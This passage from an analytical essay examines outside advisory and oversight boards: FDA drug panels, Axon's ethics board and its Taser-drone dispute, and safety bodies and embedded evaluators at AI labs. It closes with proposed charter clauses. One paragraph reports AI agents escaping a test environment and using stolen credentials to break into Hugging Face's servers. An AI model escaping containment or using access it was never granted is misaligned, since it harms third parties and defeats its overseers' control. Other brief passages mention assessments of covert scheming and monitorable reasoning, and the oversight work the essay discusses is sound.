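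A confidentiality agreement should protect specific information without preventing members from voicing their opinions. If the terms cover everything a member learns while serving, she may be unable to say that she disagrees with the company. She should also be free to say publicly that the board asked for evidence and did not get it.

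## What happens when the board says no

The convener may reject a board's advice even when the board has seen all the evidence and spoken freely. The board's influence therefore depends on how often this happens and on what members can do in response.

### How often the FDA overrules its panels

The FDA has a long public record of its advisory panels' advice and its own decisions. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015. The agency departed from its panels' advice 22% of the time. In three-quarters of these cases it was stricter than the panel, for instance by turning down a product the panel had backed.

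Daval and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their data on new drugs from 2010 to 2021, most disagreements were approvals after a negative vote. Both findings can be right, because the result depends on how long after the vote one checks.

| | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel backed the drug, FDA approved it | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Panel opposed the drug, FDA did not approve it | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
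| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 22 of 30 (73%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |

The last column leaves out eight votes that a second panel vote replaced. After one year, the FDA was stricter than the panel in 73% of disagreements, close to the figure from Zhang and colleagues, who also stopped counting at one year. The agency later approved most of the drugs it had refused after a yes vote, and it also approved more drugs that had received a no vote.

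The FDA agreed with its panels 88% of the time overall, but much less often when they opposed a drug. It still approved the drug in a third of those cases. Of the 182 decisions that matched the panel's advice by November 2022, 142 were approvals of drugs the panel had supported.

Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median time from the advisory panel's vote to approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. Companies may have used the extra time to produce better evidence, so a late approval does not necessarily mean that the FDA ignored its advisers. The FDA more clearly overruled them on two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib. The panels advised it to wait for the results of a trial, but it approved both drugs before those results were available.

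The FDA sought a second panel vote on only eight drugs, six of which the first panel had opposed. All eight second votes were positive, and the FDA approved every drug. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, interprets the agency's reluctance to reconvene panels as a way to avoid outside scrutiny before a controversial reversal. The counts are consistent with that interpretation, but also with the FDA considering the new evidence clear enough to decide alone.

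Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to disagree with a divided panel than with a united one. Officials may find a narrow vote easier to overrule. But panels also tend to divide when the evidence is ambiguous, and the agency could easily interpret such evidence differently without considering the vote.

Like the overall agreement rate, these figures don't measure how much the advice changed the decisions. A convener can also secure agreement through its choice of advisers. In November 2025, health officials announced that they would remove the boxed warnings from hormone therapy for menopause, as a group of 12 experts had recommended months earlier. Zuckerman (2025), in *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*, points out that Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, had picked all 12. His own opinion could therefore explain both their advice and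 the government's decision to follow it completely.

Axon's ethics board is a more informative case because Axon had a known plan, the board objected, and outsiders could see what changed.

### Axon's board and face recognition

Axon makes the Taser, an electric shock weapon, and is the largest American producer of police body cameras. In 2018 it set up a board to advise on the ethics of AI in policing. The board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes how the board worked.

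The board's charter included six operating principles, each a promise from Axon. Most committed the company to explaining its technology, including how its algorithms worked and what data it had trained them on. In the first, Axon promised the board a chance to discuss the pros and cons of any ethically risky technology it was considering, and a discussion before any such product launched. None of the six required Axon to respond to the board's advice.

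In other respects the board was well protected. Axon chose the first members, but those members suggested later ones, who needed the existing board's approval. Each member could receive up to $15,000 a year for two meetings, too little for most of them to depend on. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, provided the staff and largely set the agenda. Members signed non-disclosure agreements that covered products in development but left them free to discuss anything Axon had made public.

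In June 2019, the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras. It found the technology too unreliable in real conditions and less accurate for women, young people and people of colour. It asked Axon not to develop products that match faces to a database, and to respond publicly to its report. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, replied that the company would not commercialise face matching on its body cameras "at this time", according to Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*.

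The board probably had some influence on this decision. But Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on a face-matching product, so it gave up little in the short term by accepting the advice. Civil liberties groups were also campaigning against the technology, and larger companies paused sales to police in the same period. Smith's promise was also narrower than the board's request. It ruled out selling the technology for now but left Axon free to research it.

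The members later listed other successes in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). For example, Axon had withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media and promoted legislation on licence-plate readers. It had also sometimes rejected their advice, and they had stayed on the board.

### The vote on Taser drones

In 2021, Axon told the board that it planned to develop a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes more than a year of deliberation. The board considered only a small trial in which police would use the drone where they might otherwise fire a gun. It drew up safeguards, including a ban on autonomous firing and a lock that a supervisor would have to release before each shot. It then voted on whether the trial should go ahead if Axon adopted all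 the safeguards.

Eight members voted no and four voted yes. The minority argued that American police shot and killed more than 1,000 people a year, and that a weapon usable from a distance could save many of those lives. The majority took this benefit seriously but doubted that the safeguards would hold outside the trial. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies that vary widely in quality, and officers fired by one often find work at another.

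On May 24, 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later, less than three weeks after the board's vote, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. The drones would be installed in schools and linked to surveillance cameras. The board had discussed this use only briefly and never evaluated it.

Board members learned of the announcement a few days beforehand and pleaded with the company to hold back. Axon went ahead, and its announcement, reproduced by UAS Vision, noted that the board had voted on police drones before the shootings. Smith wrote on Twitter, "Now is the time to make this technology a reality" (Barrett, 2022, *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*).

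Smith explained his reasons to the Associated Press, whose stories appear in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). He said he was "catastrophically disappointed" by the police response in Uvalde, where officers waited more than an hour to confront the gunman. He wanted people to consider the idea before the pain faded and attention shifted to what could go wrong. He also stressed that Axon had not launched a product and would keep consulting the board.

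Smith had a point that a company can invite public debate without its advisers' permission. But he had announced a development programme, and the operating principles promised that the board would discuss technology Axon was considering, not just finished products. Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the board, asked what the emergency was, since Axon would have nothing ready for a couple of years even on its own best timeline.

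### The resignations and the pause

The board's first public response was a unanimous statement calling the decision "deeply regrettable", which Axon shared on Twitter soon after its own announcement. Smith told reporters the next day that the disagreement showed "our board is not a whitewash", and he continued to promote the drones. Ryan Calo, a board member, said he would not be surprised if people resigned, and Smith said he hoped they would not.

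By Sunday, June 5, nine of the 12 members had decided to leave. Al Arabiya's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022) reports that one of them told Reuters about the decision, and that later that day Smith announced Axon was pausing the project "in light of feedback". The nine said in a statement on Monday that they had lost faith in Axon as a responsible partner. Only eight members had voted against the trial, so at least one of those who resigned had supported it but evidently still objected to the failure to consult the board.

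The resignations probably helped cause the pause. The vote, the private pleas and the published dissent had all failed to stop Smith, but he changed course within hours of the news. Public criticism was also growing that weekend, so the resignations may not have been the only cause. Smith also had fairly little to give up by pausing. He called the school drone "an idea, not a product" and said it was a long way off, Police Magazine reports.

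Axon remained interested in armed drones after the pause. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that by April 2023 the company was again describing "less-lethal robotic payloads" as a long-term opportunity. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. In response to a shareholder proposal to end the work, Axon estimated that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal shootings. Axon did not share the analysis behind this figure when The Markup asked about it.

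### The successor council

Axon's old board disbanded shortly after the resignations. In September 2022, Axon announced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council led by its own vice president for community impact, and called the council independent (Axon, 2022). The council has American and British members, including academics, community leaders and advocates of restorative justice. It reviews "a limited number of early stage products per year", according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*.

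The new council may hear more from communities that deal with the police, which critics had asked for in 2018. But an Axon employee leads it, and its narrower remit makes it easier for Axon to leave out a controversial product. In September 2023, The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles. Axon later posted a year-end report for 2023. It had also removed the old board's reports from its website, though the Policing Project kept copies.

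In December 2025, Axon returned to face recognition. Police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing body cameras that could match faces against watch lists of about 7,000 people, according to an Associated Press story in the Sentinel Colorado. The 50 or so officers would not learn of matches while on patrol, and staff would analyse the results later. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and said the technology had become significantly more accurate since 2019.

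Better technology is a legitimate reason to revisit old advice, and the board had planned to do so itself. But it had set conditions, including equal accuracy across races and an open, democratic decision before any police force adopted the technology. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle could still reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police force's assessment on the day the trial became public. Friedman, by then an outsider, objected and told a reporter that Axon should publish its evaluations.

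### What a board can do after a refusal

Private objection works best before a company has committed itself. Members of Axon's board could raise concerns about face recognition while nobody was building a product, and Smith could agree without publicly reversing himself. Their pleas in the week of the drone announcement came too late for him to do the same. When a board objects privately, outsiders also can't tell whether it disagreed, or how strongly.

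Publishing a dissent solves that problem and lets the public, legislators and customers judge the argument, but it doesn't necessarily put much pressure on the convener. Smith used the board's criticism as evidence that Axon tolerated criticism, and he conceded nothing for three days. The FDA approved aducanumab despite the near-unanimous vote against it.

A duty to respond requires the convener to answer advice in writing and give reasons for any advice it declines to follow. Meta has such a duty towards its Oversight Board, yet its formal response to the board's criticism of its 2025 hate-speech rules contained no substantive commitments. The main benefit may come later, when others can check the convener's actions against its written answer. Smith's 2019 statement recorded exactly what Axon had promised on face recognition, so anyone can compare it with the Edmonton trial. A duty to respond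 is more useful if the convener must answer before it acts. If Axon had owed its board written reasons before announcing the school drones, Smith would have had to explain why a use the board had never evaluated could not wait.

Delay can achieve more than an answer, because it gives new evidence or opposition time to appear. The long gap between negative votes and approvals at the FDA suggests how useful extra time might be, although the panels could not impose a delay. At Axon, a 30-day wait would have made little difference to a product that was years away, but it would have mattered to Smith, who wanted to speak while Uvalde was still on people's minds. If a company needs to withdraw a dangerous product or fix a security flaw, however, a compulsory wait would leave people exposed for longer.

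Resignation had the quickest visible effect at Axon, but members can use it only once. The nine members who resigned could no longer question engineers or see products in development. Their non-disclosure agreements still applied, so their 2023 report used only product information that Axon had already made public. Axon could also choose their replacements. The three advisers who resigned over the FDA's approval of aducanumab had even less effect on the decision, since it had already been made.

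Members therefore have good reason to save resignation for something serious. Suppose an adviser expects to see ten more decisions during her term and has a one-in-five chance of changing each, so she can expect to change two if she stays. If resigning gives her a 60% chance of stopping the current decision, it is worth doing only if that decision matters more than three times as much as an average one. A convener who understands this can overrule her on smaller matters without prompting her to resign, even if their combined effect is large.

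Board members can, in principle, threaten to resign more than once, but the threat has to be believable. Calo's warning did not persuade Smith. A joint threat from most of the board might have been more effective, particularly if members had agreed beforehand on what would make them leave, such as a major announcement without the promised consultation.

### The threat of dissolution

A convener can also end the relationship before the board does. Twitter formed its Trust and Safety Council in 2016 for advice on problems such as harassment, child exploitation and suicide. The council grew to about 100 independent organisations and experts, who volunteered their time and had no power over the company's decisions. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. In early December, three members resigned, saying that users' safety was declining. On December 12, Twitter dissolved the council by email,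 shortly before it was due to meet company representatives.

The council's public criticism may have contributed to Musk's decision to close it, but he was also cutting staff and reversing many of the previous owners' policies, so he might have closed it anyway. He had not created the council and had staked little of his reputation on it.

The power to dissolve a board can affect its advice even if the convener never uses it. For example, a child-safety charity on a company's council may rely on its contacts at the company to get abusive posts removed quickly. If it publicly attacks the company's new policy, it could lose those contacts and be less able to help children. It may therefore praise the policy's good points and raise its doubts in private. This could be the right choice for the charity, but the public would hear milder criticism than the charity's staff think is justified.

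Axon could have closed its board at any time, but eight members still voted against the drone trial. They had other careers and only modest fees to lose, though they valued what they called an "unparalleled view" of the products police suppliers were planning. Advisers who need that access for their own work have more reason to soften their objections before the convener hears them.

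## Advisory and oversight bodies at AI labs in 2026

The leading AI labs have set up several bodies to advise on or oversee safety, but few are external advisory boards. Some are made up of directors, who can stop a release, and others of employees. In November 2026, OpenAI also agreed to let researchers from four outside organisations work inside the company on short investigations.

| Body | Members | Who chooses them | What it can stop |
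|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | Outside experts | OpenAI | Nothing |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI leaders | OpenAI | Nothing, because senior management can reject its advice |
| OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the foundation | The foundation | The release of a model |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Staff of outside organisations | Their employers, subject to OpenAI's approval in at least one case | Nothing |
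| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Outside trustees | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Nothing directly, but it elects most of the directors |
| Google DeepMind's two safety councils | Mainly employees | Google DeepMind | They review projects and make recommendations |

### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on October 14, 2025. Members advise on how ChatGPT and Sora, the company's video generator, affect people's emotions and mental health. *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reported eight members, from institutions including Harvard Medical School, Stanford and Oxford. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) lists only six, none from Stanford or Oxford, so two members seem to have left. The six include David Bickham, who studies how social media affects young people, and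 David Mohr, who studies how technology can help treat depression and anxiety.

OpenAI had already consulted many of the people it chose informally, on matters such as parental controls. Robert Ross, a former paediatrician who had run a large health foundation, also served on a commission that OpenAI set up in 2025 to advise its nonprofit. Fortune (2025) suggested that the commission could help the company look committed to its charitable mission while it needed California's attorney general to approve a restructuring.

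The published terms give members little protection. OpenAI promised them regular check-ins and recurring meetings, and said it would "remain responsible for the decisions we make". The announcement does not mention fees, a budget or fixed terms. It also gives the council no right to see test results, publish its advice or receive a written answer. Private contracts may cover some of this, but outsiders cannot read those contracts and so cannot rely on them.

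### The advice against adult mode

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The post surprised his staff, according to *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. He therefore probably had not asked the council first, although its members had met the week before. Like Rick Smith with the Taser drones, Altman had made a public commitment that he would have to reverse if his advisers objected.

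In January 2026, OpenAI briefed the council on the planned "adult mode", and every member reportedly opposed it. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and that children would find ways around the age checks. One member pointed to people who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder describes the council's opposition as a vote, but it is unclear whether the members formally voted. OpenAI had already told the members that it planned to go ahead despite their concerns.

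In early March, OpenAI postponed adult mode indefinitely, after several shorter delays, but said it was still coming. The public learned of the council's opposition after the postponement, from the Journal's report. In September, adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

### Why OpenAI held adult mode back

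So far, OpenAI has done what the council wanted, but it may have had other reasons. The company said in March that it wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. It also acknowledged internal concerns and technical problems.

The most serious known technical problem was the age check. At one point, OpenAI's system mistook about 12% of underage users for adults. Around 100 million teenagers were using ChatGPT each week, so that rate would have misclassified about 12 million of them, though many would never have looked for erotica. OpenAI replied that the system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. The errors still gave the company a strong reason to wait, whatever its advisers thought. It already faced a lawsuit from parents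 whose teenage son had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT.

Press coverage is a weaker explanation for the March delay because the Journal's report came later, unless OpenAI acted because it knew the story was coming. The report may have made it harder to set a new date, since the company would have to explain why it was ignoring a unanimous warning that was now public.

The council's advice may well have contributed to the delay. Some OpenAI employees had raised related worries, including compulsive use and the loss of real relationships, and could have cited the council in internal arguments. But the age-check errors and competing priorities could explain the delay on their own. If the age checks improved, the council's warning about emotional dependence would still apply to adults, so the advice would look much less influential if OpenAI then launched the feature without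 addressing dependence.

The case is better evidence of the council's independence than of its influence. Altman had announced the product himself and suggested that it would boost growth and revenue, yet the experts chosen by his company reportedly all told the company not to proceed. But they objected in private, and it is harder to know whether they would have felt free to publish their objection.

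### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, a power the well-being council lacks. Its members are directors, so they are not outside advisers. Altman sat on the committee but left in 2024. That September, OpenAI made it an oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

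Most safety decisions begin with employees. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a new model, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the company's leaders brief the committee on the safety tests of major models, and the committee also receives regular technical reports and meets safety staff. It therefore gets much of its information from the people whose releases it might delay, though meeting safety staff gives it some chance to check what the leaders say.

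The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls this company, and the committee is part of the foundation's board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's oversight a key part of their agreements with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, reports that the company must consider only its mission when making safety decisions, and that the committee can require it to reduce risks. Only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.

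These powers are formally strong, but most of the people who held them in late 2025 also sat on the company's board. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reports that Kolter was the exception. He had a right to observe the company's board meetings but no vote. Directors who sit on both boards know the company well, but they may be reluctant to delay a launch they have already supported as company directors. The foundation also owns a large stake in the company, so an expensive delay could leave it with less money for its charitable work.

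Nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell how the committee has used its authority. Kolter told the Associated Press that it could ask OpenAI to delay a release until certain precautions were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group that has criticised OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire its own staff, but warned that the commitments might turn out to be only "words on paper".

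In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI's safety committee may have insisted on this decision, agreed with it or only been told about it. A short public note after each major release decision could clarify the committee's role without revealing anything about the model's design.

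### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. From 2017 to 2021, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reports that he was joining the boards of both the foundation and the company, but the foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. If the other committee members have not changed, two of the five now have no vote on the company's board.

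In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on September 9, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, stressing that these were subjective estimates. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he asked the public to judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

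Appointing someone with these views is a good sign for the committee's independence in practice, since OpenAI could have chosen an expert who worried less. The appointment also gives the committee credibility before he has had to vote on a difficult release. By his own standard, outsiders should wait for evidence of what the committee does, but that evidence is hard to get because the committee's proceedings are confidential.

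Christiano's government work is a separate potential conflict of interest. When the foundation announced his appointment, he was a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates advanced AI models. He could therefore have helped the government assess OpenAI's products while overseeing the company, or advised on tests of its competitors' products. According to a footnote in the announcement, he will recuse himself in his government role from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

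The recusal covers the clearest conflicts, though it means the government loses his help with a subject he knows unusually well. It does not obviously cover general advice on standards that would apply to OpenAI and everyone else. It is also unclear from the footnote whether he will recuse himself at OpenAI when the committee discusses the company's dealings with his government colleagues. A published list of the topics he must avoid in each role would settle most of these questions.

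### The promise of access for outside evaluators

Neither the council nor the committee can examine a new model as deeply as a team of researchers working on it full time. Labs have used outside testers for this, usually under restrictive contracts. OpenAI published extracts from its agreements with testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers signed non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI offered all of them payment, which some declined, and said that payment never depended on the results.

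An incident in July 2026 increased the pressure for better oversight. OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from more access, but the argument is sound if a model can cause harm inside the company before its release.

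On September 12, after a similar pledge by Anthropic, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for their work. OpenAI wanted evaluators to examine its safety cases (structured arguments that it is adequately managing an activity's risks) and check whether staff had followed the conditions they set. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that labs would also get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

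### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not give details.

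The researchers gave their own account in an open letter. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they had acted within the company's norms:

- Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, when OpenAI was still writing its rules for such work. He later said the company had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.
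- Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. The letter stated that he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove it, then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes.

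All three denied leaking information to a news site about AI designs that are harder to monitor. They also wrote that nobody at OpenAI had asked them about a rumoured allegation involving a board-level memo. Balesni said on X that he believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an outside investigation, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. The researchers have their reputations to defend, and OpenAI has a reason not to appear to punish cooperation with evaluators. Outsiders would need to see the policies and the messages to judge.

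Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make outside oversight harder. Employees who do not know why Korbak was dismissed may decide it is safest to say very little to METR. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help even if the company was right to dismiss all three.

The researchers addressed their letter to three bodies that they said held "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI": the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. They did not name the Mission Advisory Council's members or describe its powers, so the letter does not establish whether the council is an outside advisory board. Information is also limited on the Frontier Risk Council, which OpenAI announced in December 2025. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, describes it as an advisory group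 in which experienced cybersecurity specialists would work closely with the company's teams.

### The November pilots

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on descriptions of the agreements' terms by the assessors and by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
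|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
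| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with no payment from OpenAI |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's conditions in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce's staff can use several models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI pays for computing and provides the workspace. It must also approve each member of the team, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

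Transluce controls the text of its report. This is a clear improvement on OpenAI's 2025 contracts, which required written approval. OpenAI can still request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about unreleased models, although those models may pose some of the most serious risks. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings and can hear complaints about access or redactions. This gives the directors a source of information other than the company's management, but the public has to trust them to act on it.

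Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also bars it from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits on its work as an essential part of the agreement.

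These terms give assessors far less access than employees have. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable" to employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, which would deter most employees who have a complaint about their managers.

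OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Some caution is reasonable because the programme is new and these teams will see valuable secrets. Transluce expects broader access for a second assessment in early 2027, although the two sides have not settled the details. Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

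Even assessors that take no money for a pilot may have an interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI, because they need its permission to return. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. An assessor that turns down such an offer shows some commitment to staying separate, but the possibility of another offer is the kind of future reward that worried critics of the FDA's drug advisers. OpenAI's protocols for the programme include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

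### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's best-known oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares, according to Fortune's account of the company's October 2026 filing to go public. The trust does not advise on individual products, so it can influence a release only through the directors it elects.

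The seven co-founders control most other shareholder decisions through a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote. The trust's power has no end date, but when Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Trustees who expected such a vote might hesitate to elect directors whom the shareholders would strongly dislike. Anthropic has also worked with outside evaluators. In November 2026, a METR report on how AI was speeding up the company's research prompted some calls for regulation.

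Google DeepMind relies mainly on internal review. In April 2025, it described an AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, that analyses the risks of highly capable AI and recommends safety measures. It works with a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired at the time by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, which reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles. Employees can see more than most outsiders and raise problems early, but their pay and promotion depend on the company. Neither council replaces the outside scrutiny that DeepMind Health's reviewers once provided for its medical work.

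### Which laws require outside audits

Illinois is the first US state to require regular outside audits of AI labs. Its law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large developers of frontier models to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. California's law, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to have annual independent audits.

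OpenAI publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law. The document also summarises OpenAI's safety policies under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records its reasons, drawing on recommendations from its internal Safety Advisory Group and from outside experts "as available and appropriate". That wording lets OpenAI decide when outside advice is appropriate, so an auditor who checked only whether the company had followed its framework might have no grounds to object if it had consulted no outside experts.

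## Design criteria for an AI lab's safety advisory board

A lab can write a duty to consult into its advisory board's charter, so that it no longer chooses when to seek outside advice. The charter also needs other commitments, and earlier boards show which ones.

The table lists eleven clauses and the kind of support for each. Support is "measured" if researchers have compared how people behave with and without something close to the arrangement, "case-based" if it comes from events at particular boards, and "reasoned" if it is only an argument. None of the measurements come from AI companies. The exact numbers in the clauses, such as 21 days, are judgement calls.

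| Charter clause | Finding behind it | Support | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside bodies that the company does not fund name three candidates for each seat, and the company picks one. Members serve a single five-year term. | Replacing two members could have reversed six of the FDA peptide panel's votes. | Case-based | Slower appointments, and perhaps members who know less about the company's models |
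| The company can remove a member only for misconduct, missed meetings or an undeclared conflict, and only if two-thirds of the other members agree. | The US health secretary dismissed all 17 vaccine advisers, including those without conflicts. | Case-based | A poor adviser may stay for years |
| Members accept only their fee from the company, and nothing from its rivals, during their term and for two years afterwards. | FDA advisers with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting for its drug. | Measured during service, case-based afterwards | Fewer qualified candidates |
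| The company pays five years' budget into a trust whose trustees it does not appoint, then pays for each later year five years ahead. | Meta cut its Oversight Board's funding and told members it might stop paying after 2028. | Case-based | Money committed to a board that may work badly |
| The board publishes each member's fees, grants, shares and close personal ties. An outside ethics officer decides who must stand aside. | In an experiment, compulsory disclosure cut the share of advisers who chose a conflict from 63% to 33%. | Measured, in a laboratory | Less privacy for members |
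| The company consults the board at least 21 days before releasing a major model, and whenever its safety staff disagree about one. Any three members can add a question or call a meeting. | Axon announced Taser drones for schools, a use its board had never evaluated. | Case-based | Slower releases and more meetings |
| Members vote simultaneously, and the minutes record each vote by name. | About 9% of sequential votes on FDA panels were "herd votes". | Measured for simultaneous voting, reasoned for names | Public pressure on individual members |
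| The board and its two full-time analysts can see whatever the company's own risk assessors see. Employees can speak to them without permission. | DeepMind Health's reviewers could look almost anywhere but lacked the time. | Case-based | Staff time and a greater risk of leaks |
| The board publishes its advice and any dissents. The company has five working days to request redactions, and an outside lawyer settles disputes. The company can cite the board only in words the board has approved. | DuPont publicised its reviewers' involvement but left out their doubts. | Case-based | Embarrassment, and more cautious conversations |
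| The company answers advice in writing before it acts. If two-thirds of members oppose a release, the directors must decide, publish their reasons and then wait 14 days, except in an emergency. | Axon's written answer in 2019 let outsiders compare its later face-recognition trial with its promise. | Case-based for the answer, reasoned for the wait | Lost sales, and time for rivals to catch up |
| The company needs the board's consent to change the charter. It must give a year's public notice before closing the board, and any new owner inherits these duties. | Google closed its AI council after nine days. | Case-based | A failed board lasts another year |

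### Applying the clauses at a lab

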